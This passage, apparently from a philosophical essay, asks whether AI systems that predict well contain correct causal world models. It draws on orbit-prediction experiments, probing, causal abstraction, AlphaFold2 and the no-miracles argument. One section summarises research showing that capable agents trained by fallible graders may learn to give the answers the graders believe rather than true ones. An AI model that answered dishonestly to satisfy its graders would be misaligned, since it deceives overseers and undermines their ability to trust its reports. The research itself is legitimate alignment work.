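A network can also predict well from a correct description that leaves out the forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found this in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) when they tried to repair the orbit experiment.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the original failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins, and neighbouring bins started with unrelated random codes, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, and a network can't find an inverse-square law without an accurate measure of distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate.

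This fixed the predictions, but it didn't by itself produce Newton's law. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse (R² about 0.998) better than the force (about 0.9). With two, the force was encoded better, at about 0.999 compared with about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law makes the next position depend only on the current one and the one before:

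next ≈ 2 × current − previous − GM·Δt²·r/|r|³

Here r is the current position measured from the star, GM sets the strength of the star's pull and Δt is the time step. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star. A network given only two positions can't fit a curve to a long history, so it has to compute the bend.

The networks with long contexts predicted better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by accuracy would therefore have chosen a Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues conclude that predicting well is necessary but not sufficient for having a world model. They speculate that only a Newtonian network could handle radically new situations.

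Which network predicts better depends on the intervention. If a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star with GM = 1 gets a kick that raises its speed by 10%, its new orbit reaches out to a distance of about 1.53. A network that continues the ellipse fitted to the planet's last 100 positions will predict that the planet stays at distance 1, and will keep making errors while old positions remain in the fit. A network that applies the two-step rule will be accurate again as soon as it has two positions from after the kick.

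If the planet were left alone but the star were twice as heavy from the start, the two-step rule would bend the path only half as much as it should. Liu and colleagues fixed GM at 1 in all their data, and the star's pull can't be inferred from two positions. A model that fits an ellipse and estimates the planet's speed from its past positions could still be right, because orbits around heavier stars are also ellipses.

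So the "Newtonian" network has learned one force field, in which the force depends only on position, and not the law for stars of any mass. Both tests need only the networks' outputs. Liu and colleagues told the two apart by looking inside, but a kick would probably have done it as well. (Newton's own law is in a similar position. Lopez-Paz quotes Nozick's remark that its predictions succeed, although the theory is false, where they match those of relativity.)

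### Whether the orbit network was fairly tested

One could object that the orbit network's main training required it to predict positions, not forces, and that it learned to do so almost perfectly. Saying it has the "wrong mechanism" therefore seems like faulting Kepler for describing orbits without Newton's account of the forces behind them.

The physics of the main experiment strengthens this objection. Gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally, and Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so a planet's mass barely affects its path. But the force on a planet is proportional to its mass. The simulated planets ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ of the sun's mass, so two planets could follow nearly the same path while the force on one was 10,000 times the force on the other. Even someone who understood Newton's laws perfectly couldn't use the orbits to tell which planet was which.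 The oracle could distinguish them only because it was given their masses.

Vafa and colleagues could reply that, in the experiment behind the five formulas, they supplied two true force values from every test system. A planet's mass doesn't change along its orbit, so one force value and its distance determine the force at any other distance. They could add that the language models received ten true force values per system and still mostly failed.

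They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both bodies visibly move and the masses can be inferred from their motions. The network again did poorly on the probe, and the formula recovered from its force predictions was F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which omits one of the masses and gets the effect of distance wrong.

Whether the force test is relevant depends on what is claimed for the orbit network. Developers present foundation models, which are large networks trained on general data, as a basis for tasks beyond their original training. If the same claim is made for an orbit network, it is reasonable to test it on forces. But the force results give no reason to doubt the narrower claim that the network predicts orbits.

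Even these replies don't settle why the network failed. Perhaps it never represented the relevant state, as Liu and colleagues' diagnosis suggests. Or it may have represented the state in a form that brief retraining couldn't exploit, much as the taxi network had a map that it sometimes used incorrectly. Either way, its accuracy on orbits was poor evidence that it could predict forces. Anyone who wants to use the network to predict how a planet responds to a push should first compare its predictions with simulations of pushed planets.

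## Whether the causal model is inside the system

The theorems about robust agents show only that an observer can compute a causal model from such an agent's behavior. Like the tests of the orbit network, they do not establish what happens inside the system.

Richens and Everitt call the policy and the causal model informationally equivalent, meaning that anyone who has one can compute the other. "Policy" here includes the agent's response to every shift.

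A chart of straight-line distances between towns is informationally equivalent to a map in much the same way. Each can be worked out from the other, except that the distances don't determine the map's orientation or whether it is mirrored. A driver who has memorised the chart could use it to draw the map, but may never have done so and may not have noticed that three of the towns lie on a line.

Informational equivalence holds however a system stores its information. It makes the causal content recoverable but doesn't show that the content is operative, which requires the system to have and use an internal state that represents the environment. A network could represent air pressure internally and never use that representation.

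### A table that stores the right decisions

In the guessing task described earlier, the agent guesses whether Y is 0 or 1, while an observer forces X to a value or leaves it alone, and forces Y to 0 with probability q. Suppose the agent is just a table with 303 rows, one for each of the three treatments of X at every q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each row contains the better guess. For values of q between rows, the agent uses the nearest row, and its regret never exceeds 0.008.

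An observer can recover nearly the same causal model as before from the table by finding where the guesses change, even though no row contains a probability of either variable.

Another agent stores three probabilities (0.5 for X = 1, and 0.8 and 0.6 for Y = 1 given each value of X) and calculates its guess each time. Its guess matches the table's in every row. The extraction procedure takes only the guesses as input, so it returns the same model for both agents. No theorem that starts from behaviour in these tests could distinguish them.

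The two agents differ when something changes that the tests did not cover. Suppose the 0.8 rises to 0.9. The calculating agent has to correct one number, while the table needs 12 new entries. Or suppose a correct guess of 1 now scores 2 points instead of 1. With X forced to 1 and q = 0.5, guessing 1 is worth 0.8 points and guessing 0 is worth 0.6. The calculating agent can work this out, but the table still gives 0. The table contains enough information to find the right guess, but the calculation has to be done outside it.

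### Does the extraction procedure do the work?

Many people would deny that such a table understands anything. The forum post *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* generalizes this objection, arguing that an agent has a "world model" only if its thinking draws on a distinct internal part that represents the world. The theorem shows only that an observer can reconstruct a model by asking the right questions.

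The post adds that the observer also chooses the variables. An observer who asked a person or language model about sodium intake and arterial stiffness would get a different causal graph than one who asked the same system about dietary habits and life expectancy. According to the post, if the system had its own world model, that model would come with its own variables.

One reply to the suspicion that the observer invented the model is that the procedure can't be the source of the facts it extracts. *General agents contain world models* points out that its algorithm is the same for every agent and environment covered by the theorem, and that the agent's policy is its only input. If we run it on agents from two different environments and get different probabilities, the difference must come from the policies. This answers the suspicion, but it doesn't show that the agent has a model in any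 richer sense. Researchers can reconstruct past rainfall from tree rings without concluding that the tree has a model of the climate.

Another reply is that the theorems were only meant to show identifiability, meaning that the policy determines the model. *General agents contain world models* says this explicitly. Its proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and the paper makes no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Richens and Everitt are less guarded. They say that a doctor who adapts to new wards without retraining "must know" the relevant causal relations, and they head one passage "No competence without understanding", though they put "understanding" in quotation marks and define it as having learned a causal model. If the claim is only about identifiability, it is correct, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to apply the model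 to a new task.

Two papers from 2026 keep to this narrow sense. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the extraction result to agents that see only part of the environment and act partly at random. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much information about the environment a policy carries if it is optimal for a single reward, and finds that it carries only part of it. Neither result requires the agent to use that information for anything beyond its policy.

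One could also reply that no real system could be such a table. A variable with two values allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, forcing it to 0, forcing it to 1, or swapping its values. With 20 variables there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion, and with 100 there are about 10⁶⁰, not counting mixtures. No training process could supply 10⁶⁰ rows, and no computer could store them. A causal model of 100 such variables, each with at most three direct causes, needs at most 800 probabilities and a list of arrows. So any physical system that handles all those shifts must generate its decisions from something far smaller than the table.

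This argument is a good reason to expect structure inside a very robust agent. It doesn't show that the structure is a causal model, because many overlapping rules of thumb could also be much smaller than the table. The argument is also weak for systems tested on only a few hundred shifts, because a network can memorise that many cases, as the cow-and-camel classifiers memorised their exceptions.

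### Acting as if one had a causal model

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look beyond a system's behaviour. Daniel Dennett, whom Richens and Everitt cite for their notion of an agent, held roughly that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a believer. On that view, we can correctly say that the table believes Y is 1 with probability 0.8, so long as this predicts its guesses.

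Representation theorems make this "as if" precise. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, consider a person who ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the pressure is low, raise it; otherwise do nothing". If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, they prove that there is a causal model, a probability p for each set of background conditions u, and a utility function U, such that the person prefers A to B exactly when

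Σᵤ p(u) × U(outcome of A in u) > Σᵤ p(u) × U(outcome of B in u).

An observer can infer a person's causal beliefs from their indifference between interventions. Suppose that, in some fully described situation, a sailor is indifferent between do(pressure = low) and do(pressure = low, storm = yes). Halpern and Piermont interpret this to mean that the sailor believes low pressure would bring a storm anyway, so forcing one adds nothing. This works only if the sailor cares about storms. Someone who cared about nothing would be indifferent between all interventions, and every causal model would fit their preferences. Halpern and Piermont also work out when the model is unique. Schenone's earlier paper *Causality* (2018) gives axioms under which a single causal graph represents a person's preferences.

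These theorems assume coherent preferences, whereas Richens and Everitt assume success in the actual environment. A sailor who thinks that barometer readings cause storms can have perfectly coherent preferences, and Halpern and Piermont's method would then recover that false model. *General agents contain world models* stresses this difference, noting that one may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random, even though such an agent clearly doesn't need a model. The paper's own procedure can also recover an agent's subjective model, but only if we assume that the agent has one and mostly acts in line with it.

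The "as if" reading is enough for an observer who only wants to learn about X and Y, because if both agents are reliable, the table's guesses support the same conclusions about them as the calculating agent's do. But an observer who wants to predict what the system will do under a new scoring rule has to know which kind of agent it is.

### Reading a network's activity

One way to find out is to look inside. The usual starting point is a *probe*, which is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. To probe a forecasting network for air pressure, a researcher would:

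1. Run the network on many days' data and record the activity of one layer.
2. Label each recording with that day's true pressure.
3. Fit a simple function, often a weighted sum, that predicts the label from the recording.
4. Check its predictions on recordings left out of the fit.

If the predictions are accurate, the layer carries information about the pressure, but the network may not use it. For example, if the inputs include the day of the week, a probe can probably read the day from the early layers, even if the day makes no difference to the forecast. Because the researcher supplied the labels, it can also be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or the combination of the two, as *General agents contain world models* points out.

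Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. In the best-known example, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello. They found a representation of the board in the network's activations and edited it to represent a different board. According to Richens and Everitt, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even when that position was outside the training distribution. In 2023 Neel Nanda reported that the representation was linear, which means it can be read with a weighted sum of the activations.

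The edits are good evidence that the network used its representation of the board. The circularity that *General agents contain world models* warns of doesn't arise here, because researchers can observe whether the network responds consistently to an edit rather than assume that it does. A more serious limitation is that a board is a state, whereas a world model also has to capture how moves change the board. To test that, researchers would have to edit the represented move and check whether the right discs change colour on the represented board.

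Vafa and colleagues later retrained an Othello transformer on new tasks, and it performed poorly. This doesn't contradict the editing result, because a network can use its representation of the board to choose legal moves without making all of the board available for a new task.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a general standard for such claims. Under this standard, a simple algorithm describes a network correctly if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts of the network.

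Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. A researcher can test this by running the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then repeating the first run with the activity that supposedly holds S replaced by the corresponding activity from the second run. If the claim is right, the output should change from 6 to 12, because S is now 9 and c is still 3. If swaps between other pairs of inputs also give the predicted sums, the network matches the algorithm under these interventions as well as in its ordinary answers.

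The test needs an *alignment map*, which specifies which activity corresponds to each value of S. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. A successful match is then no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Roughly, a powerful enough map can recover the inputs from the activity and compute S itself.

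Most researchers avoid this by using only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to. If only a complicated map gives accurate results, either the network stores S in a complicated way or the map is doing the addition. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy without an assumption about how networks encode information.

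This problem resembles the objection to the theorems but is more serious here. The theorems use the same procedure for every agent, whereas researchers fit an alignment map to each network, so the map may supply computation that the network lacks. Learning what a network uses therefore requires an assumption about encoding that the behavioural theorems don't need.

### Which evidence supports which claim

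Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about the insides of language models by Pearl's three layers: observation, intervention and counterfactuals. An intervention here changes a network's activity, not the weather or any other part of its environment. The table applies their distinctions to a network that decides whether a walker should take a coat.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
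|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the pressure from the activity | The activity carries information about the pressure | Whether the decision depends on it |
| Replacing part of the activity changes the decision | That part can affect the decision on the tested inputs | Whether other parts could do the same, and whether the effect holds on new inputs |
| Adding a "low pressure" pattern makes a coat more likely | Researchers can steer the decision with the pattern | Whether the pattern stands for pressure or for several things at once |

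Suppose someone claims that the network would have left the coat at home today if a certain part of its activity had been missing. This is a counterfactual about a single case, so average effects over many days aren't enough to establish it. To say that a pattern of activity represents pressure, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that it works across different distributions, has specific effects, and combines properly with the network's other computations.

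In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. These claims weren't necessarily wrong. Joshi and colleagues treated verbs such as "encodes" as possible causal claims, but acknowledge that many researchers use these words only by convention.

### Accurate models and false answers

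Asking the system what it believes would be simpler, but it is difficult to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the environment's true causal model from the agent's *subjective* causal model. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the subjective model. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and repeats it is honest but not truthful.

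Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal under every distribution shift. They restate Richens and Everitt's theorem as a result about agents' beliefs, saying that as an agent approaches robust capability, its subjective model approaches the true one. The original proof concerned what an observer can compute, so the restatement goes beyond it unless "subjective model" covers anything the policy encodes. Friedl and colleagues do allow the representation to be implicit. They also define an agent as a map from shifts to policies, so a lookup table with the optimal policy for every shift would count as robustly capable.

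They then prove, under Richens and Everitt's assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, provided that its observations determine the answer. But such an agent might not answer honestly.

Suppose an agent has to say whether it is windy, and graders who can't see outside check its answers against a wind gauge. On some training days the gauge sticks at "no wind", and the agent knows this but the graders don't. If it is windy on such a day, the agent scores only by saying there is no wind. Friedl and colleagues prove that whenever graders make mistakes of a kind the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it gives the answers the graders believe. The better its model of the wind, the gauge and the graders, the more reliably it will give false answers on windy days when the gauge is stuck.

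If the gauge never sticks during training, an honest agent and one that reports the graders' conclusions give the same answers and get the same scores. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce either agent if it does not favor one over another when their scores are equal. The result requires success only on the training shifts, and it shows that the dishonest agent could arise, not that it will. It also assumes that the agent and its developers share the same variables, and it covers questions about the values of those variables but not about what causes what.

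Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. But a probe for wind could have the same fault as the agent. If a researcher labels the recordings with the gauge's readings, and the gauge never sticks, the probe could learn to predict what the graders will conclude instead of whether it is windy. To find out which it had learned, the researcher would need recordings from days when the gauge was stuck and somebody outside had noted the wind.

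## The argument from success to truth

An observer who can't check a system's internals for a correct causal model may still think that its long success under changing conditions would be too great a coincidence if it were wrong about the world. Philosophers of science have debated the same argument about scientific theories for decades. *Scientific realists* believe that the best theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Anti-realists accept that these theories predict well, but deny that this is a reason to believe their claims about unobservable things.

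The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that if theories about electrons are only tools for predicting what instruments will show, their success depends on a "cosmic coincidence". In 1975 Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". *A deductive variation on the no miracles argument* (Golemon and Graber, 2023) lays out this *no-miracles argument* as follows.

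1. Without realism, nobody has a satisfactory explanation of why science predicts so well.
2. Realism explains it.
3. So realism is probably true.

The conclusion follows by *inference to the best explanation*, in which someone accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals do. Arthur Fine objected that this argument is circular. Anti-realists doubt that such inferences lead to the truth about unobservable things, so an argument that relies on one assumes the point in dispute.

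Realists usually count only some successes as evidence of truth. Alai, in *Bayesian “No Miracle Argument” and the Priors of Truth*, requires a prediction to be novel, meaning that scientists did not use the predicted phenomenon, or anything similar, to build the theory. The prediction must also be improbable, so that a false theory would be unlikely to get it right by luck. Even then, its success supports only the hypotheses essential to making it. Alai imagines someone who believes that Zeus makes it rain whenever the barometer is low. This person's forecasts succeed, but they use only the assumption that a low barometer goes with rain, so their success is no evidence that Zeus causes the rain.

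The same restriction applies to causal content. Successfully forecasting storms from barometers that no one has tampered with does not support a claim about causes, because the correlation between barometer readings and storms is enough to make the forecasts.

### AlphaFold2 and the argument for AI

In 2024 the philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel asked whether anyone who accepts the no-miracles argument for theories must also accept it for AI systems. Their main example is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. At CASP14, a round of the field's biennial competition, AlphaFold2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up.

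AlphaFold2 learned mainly from a database of known protein structures, but it doesn't just look up the closest match. Its first stage, the Evoformer, forms a hypothesis about the structure, including which parts of the protein lie close together. A second stage uses this hypothesis to work out the positions of the backbone and side chains, refining them step by step. Rowbottom and colleagues think that AlphaFold2's success would be mysterious unless it represented the shapes of proteins. If the Evoformer were systematically wrong about which parts lie close together, the final predictions would be less accurate.

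They answer three objections to treating such a system like a theory.

- **It contains no sentences that could be true.** They replace approximate truth with accurate representation. A map isn't a sentence, but it can still be accurate about the length of the Nile.
- **It has no intentions, and on some accounts nothing represents anything unless somebody intends it to.** They reply that the leading naturalistic theories of the mind explain what brain states are about by their causes, structure or function. The same explanations could apply to a network.
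- **It contains no identifiable theory.** They reply that predictions never come from a theory alone. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, he used Newton's law of gravitation, but also an idealised model, many approximations and a rule about the spacing of planets that is far from true in general. What explains such a success is the accuracy of the whole apparatus.

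Let S mean that an AI system predicts successfully, A that it accurately represents the targets of its task, and F the observed share of such systems that succeed. Their argument is then:

P(S | A, F) is high. P(S | not A, F) is low. Therefore P(A | S, F) is high.

The argument about theories has the same form, with approximate truth in place of accuracy. Rowbottom and colleagues claim only that the two arguments "stand or fall together", not that either is sound. An anti-realist could therefore argue that the AI version's conclusion is absurd, and so reject the argument about theories too.

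Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion covers only the task's targets. For AlphaFold2, the target is a protein's final shape. An accurate representation of that shape need not include how the protein folds or what would happen if someone interfered with the folding.

Some philosophers doubt the claim about representation itself. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that many attempts to interpret networks assume a richer kind of representation than anyone has established. *Explaining AI's successes* (April 2026), from Rowbottom's group, gives a more cautious version of the argument from success. It argues that predictive success supports the existence of *quasi-representations*, which would count as representations if they were about something. Its example is GraphCast, an AI system for global weather forecasting. Such a network could contain a pattern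 of activity that tracks air pressure and affects the forecast as pressure should, whether or not it is "about" pressure. The paper points out that even an anti-realist can accept this much. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how the network will cope with a tampered instrument, because the answer depends on whether the pattern keeps tracking the pressure.

### Prediction without a theory

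Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, see the success of machine learning as a challenge to realism. They argue that a learning algorithm makes "naked predictions", which are numbers with no account of what exists or how it works. If naked predictions are enough to build bridges and cure diseases, science may not need theories at all, let alone belief in the things they describe.

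Hooker and Hooker imagine that Newton never found the law of gravitation but had a learning machine that predicted the motions of planets and moons. If he examined its internal states, he would probably find numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print. The machine could use these relationships, but he couldn't read the inverse-square law off them. Hooker and Hooker still defend realism, mainly because people value understanding what the world is made of, but they concede that this value is separate from the value of prediction.

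Hooker and Hooker's case is weaker than it looks on two points. First, a network that people can't interpret may still contain a representation. Researchers have since read board positions and gravitational forces out of networks' activity. Second, Hooker and Hooker say that with enough data, a learning algorithm's predictions converge on those of the true model. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that purely observational data almost never guarantee this for predictions about interventions. Hooker and Hooker consider the reply that knowing what is possible or necessary only makes prediction easier for humans, but the effects of an intervention are also something to predict.

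It is also unclear how much machine learning depends on theory. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that no method can begin to learn from data without concepts or theory. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, hold that building machine learning models is mostly independent of theory in the field where they are applied. AlphaFold2 fits Andrews's view better. Its designers used the knowledge that related proteins fold in similar ways and built in geometric constraints that any physical structure must satisfy.

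Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) takes a position between the realist and the anti-realist readings. It reconstructs a network's prediction as an argument whose premises are that the input is correct and that the world behaves so that the network's function turns correct inputs into correct outputs. A good track record is evidence for the second premise, but that premise specifies no law, cause or mechanism. It might break down into premises that do, but nobody can tell from the track record alone whether it does.

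Beisbart grants that success over an extremely broad range of cases would make it plausible that a network tracks real laws or causes. He thinks the range of present networks is too narrow for this, so they may succeed by using correlations. Even a network known to use explanatory information might contain only a possible explanation, not the actual one.

One apparent exception is a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built Newton's second and third laws into the network and designed parts of it to represent forces. Success is much better evidence that a network has the right law if its designers have already ruled out most of the wrong ones.

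### Survivors and near misses

The first premise of the no-miracles argument is that only realism explains success. Bas van Fraassen offered another explanation in 1980. We can explain why mice run from cats without supposing that mice understand cats, because the mice that didn't run were killed. In the same way, scientists discard theories that fail, so the theories still in use are successful whether or not they are true. This explanation fits machine learning even better than it fits science, because training adjusts a network until its errors are small, and developers then discard the networks that score badly.

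Jarrett Leplin replied that this explains why we have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. The rules of entry explain why everyone in a Wimbledon final plays well, but a finalist wins matches because of strength and technique. Rowbottom and colleagues apply the point to AlphaFold2. It would predict just as well if it had come into existence on DeepMind's servers without any training, so its training history can't be what makes it succeed now.

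*The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* denies that a particular success has to be explained. Suppose a company promises you a psychic, and Clara correctly names the three-digit number you are thinking of. You then learn that 100,000 people guessed and the company picked Clara at random from those who were right. About 100 people would guess correctly by luck, so unless real psychics are common, Clara was probably lucky, and there is nothing further about her to explain.

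Clara probably won't guess right again, though, because a lucky guesser has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the next number you think of. Selection explains success at the task the candidates were selected for, so it gives no reason to expect success at an unrelated one. Van Fraassen can reply that surviving theories have latched on to real regularities in nature, which may continue to hold. A distribution shift tests that reply for a learned system. The cow-and-camel classifier relied on a real regularity that didn't hold for cows on sand.

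The second premise is that realism explains success. Larry Laudan objected that a true theory will make true predictions, but an approximately true one may not. For example, a walker's model of the weather might be perfect except that it has the barometer's dial backwards. With the rewards used earlier, this one mistake reduces the walker's reward by 8.96 points a day, which is worse than ignoring the barometer.

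In the setting of Richens and Everitt's theorems, approximate truth brings success if "approximately true" means that all of a causal model's probabilities are nearly right, but not if the term also covers a model, like the walker's, with most of its arrows right and one badly wrong.

### How rare correct models are

Suppose both premises are true, so correct models usually succeed and incorrect ones usually fail. Most successful models could still be incorrect if correct models are rare enough. Ignoring this is the base-rate fallacy.

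Imagine 10,000 trained models, of which 100 have a correct causal model of their environment. A correct model passes a test under some distribution shift with probability 0.95, and an incorrect one with probability 0.05. About 95 correct models and 495 incorrect ones will pass. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model is correct, given that it passed, is

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

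So the observer should assign a probability of 0.16 to the model being correct. That is 16 times the starting probability, or *prior*, of 0.01, but the model is still probably wrong.

Suppose the 590 models that passed the first shift are tested on a second, and that the two shifts are independent, meaning that among correct models, and also among incorrect ones, passing the first does not change the chance of passing the second. About 90 correct models and 25 incorrect ones pass, and the probability that a passing model is correct rises to 0.78. If the second test instead repeats the first, all 590 pass again and the probability stays at 0.16.

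Golemon and Graber's version of the no-miracles argument shows how easy it is to overlook the prior probability. In their example, half the balls in an urn weigh 12 ounces, and someone twice uses a rule about red balls to predict a drawn ball's weight correctly. If the rule is false, the chance of two correct predictions is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Golemon and Graber conclude that the rule's premises are true with probability 0.75, but that follows only if the premises already had a probability of about 0.43. With a prior of 0.01, two correct predictions raise the probability to about 0.04.

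Rowbottom and colleagues agree that a no-miracles argument about a single theory commits the base-rate fallacy. That is why their version includes F, the share of systems that succeed, from which an observer can work out the prior:

share that are accurate = (share that succeed − P(S | not A)) / (P(S | A) − P(S | not A)).

This step comes from the philosophers Dawid and Hartmann. In their illustration, accurate theories succeed with probability 0.9, inaccurate ones succeed with probability 0.1, and 30% of all theories succeed. These figures imply that 25% of all theories are accurate, as are 75% of the successful ones.

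This works only if the observer knows how often inaccurate systems succeed. If the figure is 0.29 instead of 0.1, the same 30% success rate means that fewer than 2% of all systems are accurate, and only about 5% of the successful ones. The success rate must also account for unpublished failures. If someone counts only the AI systems that scientists use and finds that 90% succeed, the formula with the original figures implies that every system is accurate, but the rate may be high because developers discarded the ones that failed.

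Alai argues that the prior is less of a problem in science because scientists don't pick hypotheses at random. For example, there have been only two basic hypotheses about the layout of the solar system, and one was true. A successful prediction can also make up for a low prior if it was improbable enough. Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position to within a degree, and Alai puts the probability of doing so by luck at about 0.00003. If only one hypothesis in 10,000 is true, this success alone raises the probability of Le Verrier's hypothesis to 0.77.

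A learned model is rarely put to a test like that. The barometer-following policy is certain to pass when the climate becomes stormier, even though it has no causal model. Nobody has recorded how often a given training method produces correct causal models, either.

Researchers could build at least part of such a record by writing simulations whose causal structure they know, training many systems in them, and counting how many of the systems that pass a test have the right model. This would also soften Fine's charge of circularity, because the researchers would be checking the inference against known answers. Alai describes Galileo doing something similar in Venice, when he pointed a telescope at the town of Chioggia so that bystanders could compare the view with what they knew. Van Fraassen and others object that an instrument's reliability on things we can see doesn't establish its reliability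 on things we can't. Similarly, a training method that works in simulations might not work in a hospital.

### Tests that a wrong model would fail

The ratio of 0.95 to 0.05 changed the probability in the example. Passing a test raises belief in a model only to the extent that correct models are more likely to pass than incorrect ones. The table uses the same prior of 0.01.

| Tests passed | Probability that the model is correct |
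|---|---|
| One shift that was in the training data, which 95% of both kinds pass | 0.01 |
| One new shift | 0.16 |
| One new shift, then an exact repeat | 0.16 |
| One new shift, then ten slight variations on it | 0.22 |
| Two independent new shifts | 0.78 |
| Three independent new shifts | 0.99 |

For the fourth row, suppose that 99% of the remaining correct models and 95% of the remaining incorrect ones pass each variation. Passing ten such tests adds far less evidence than passing one independent shift. A failure counts as much as a success. If the model passes two independent shifts and fails the third, the probability falls back to 0.16.

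The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues differently for a similar view of testing. She holds that a claim has passed a *severe test* only if the test would very probably have exposed any faults in the claim. By that standard, jamming the needle at low severely tests whether a system knows that barometers don't cause storms, but jamming it at high doesn't. Mayo doesn't assign prior probabilities to hypotheses, so she wouldn't calculate the figure of 0.16 and doesn't have to guess how rare correct models are. On the Bayesian calculation, however, a model that passes a severe test can still be more likely wrong than right.

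Data from outside the training distribution may still be too familiar to test a model severely. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a network on tissue images from one Dutch hospital to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on new slides from that hospital and 0.94 on slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently.

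The network had never seen any of these images, but its correct answers may still not be genuine predictions. Philosophers distinguish predicting evidence from *accommodating* it, which means building a theory to fit it. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that, for a network, the difference depends on how the patterns in a new input relate to the patterns for which training selected the network. If the two are much alike, a correct answer is largely an accommodation. They conclude that this is true of most successful outputs of machine-learning models. If they are right, the no-miracles argument applies to fewer AI successes than it first seems, because Rowbottom and colleagues restrict it to cases with many successful novel predictions.

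In *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument*, Alai reports Dieks's objection that success does not require truth, since scientists could search methodically for hypotheses that merely fit all observable facts. Alai replies that no such method exists for radically new phenomena, because extrapolation from past data reaches only similar ones. Training a network is the kind of method Dieks describes, so an incorrect model that kept succeeding under radically new shifts would count against Alai's reply.

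Passing severe tests does not always make a model likely to be correct. The calculation assumed that every incorrect model fails an independent shift 95% of the time. Suppose instead that one in a hundred of the incorrect models, or 99 of them, would pass every test anyone can run. The second medical model is like this if nobody can hold the patients' blood pressure fixed. Even if the 100 correct models never failed, the survivors would always include these 99 incorrect ones, so the probability that a surviving model is correct could never rise much above one half.

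### Trusting the output but not the mechanism

An observer may not need a belief about the mechanism. *Reliabilists* such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. For example, people were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood vision.

Under reliabilism, an observer can be justified in believing a network's forecasts but not in believing that it has the right causal model. Suppose a network's storm forecasts are right 95% of the time. Someone who believes each forecast is using a process that yields truth 95% of the time, so those beliefs are justified. Someone who believes that a network has the right causal model whenever it passes one new shift is using a process that yields truth 16% of the time in the example above, so that belief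 is not justified.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends a related position, arguing against Inkeri Koskinen that scientists can trust AI without full transparency. This fits Beisbart's analysis, in which a track record supports the claim that the network's function gives correct outputs, and scientists can accept that claim without knowing any explanation the network might contain.

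The weakness of reliabilism is that a process is reliable only under certain conditions. Success on slides from two hospitals justified trust in Pizzochero and Ratti's network, but that success may not extend to a third hospital with a very different stain. Someone who knew that the network relied on the shape of cells and not their colour would have a reason to expect it to be as reliable there. Without such knowledge of the mechanism, the third hospital has to collect its own labelled slides and test the network on them.

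### Believing only in the relations

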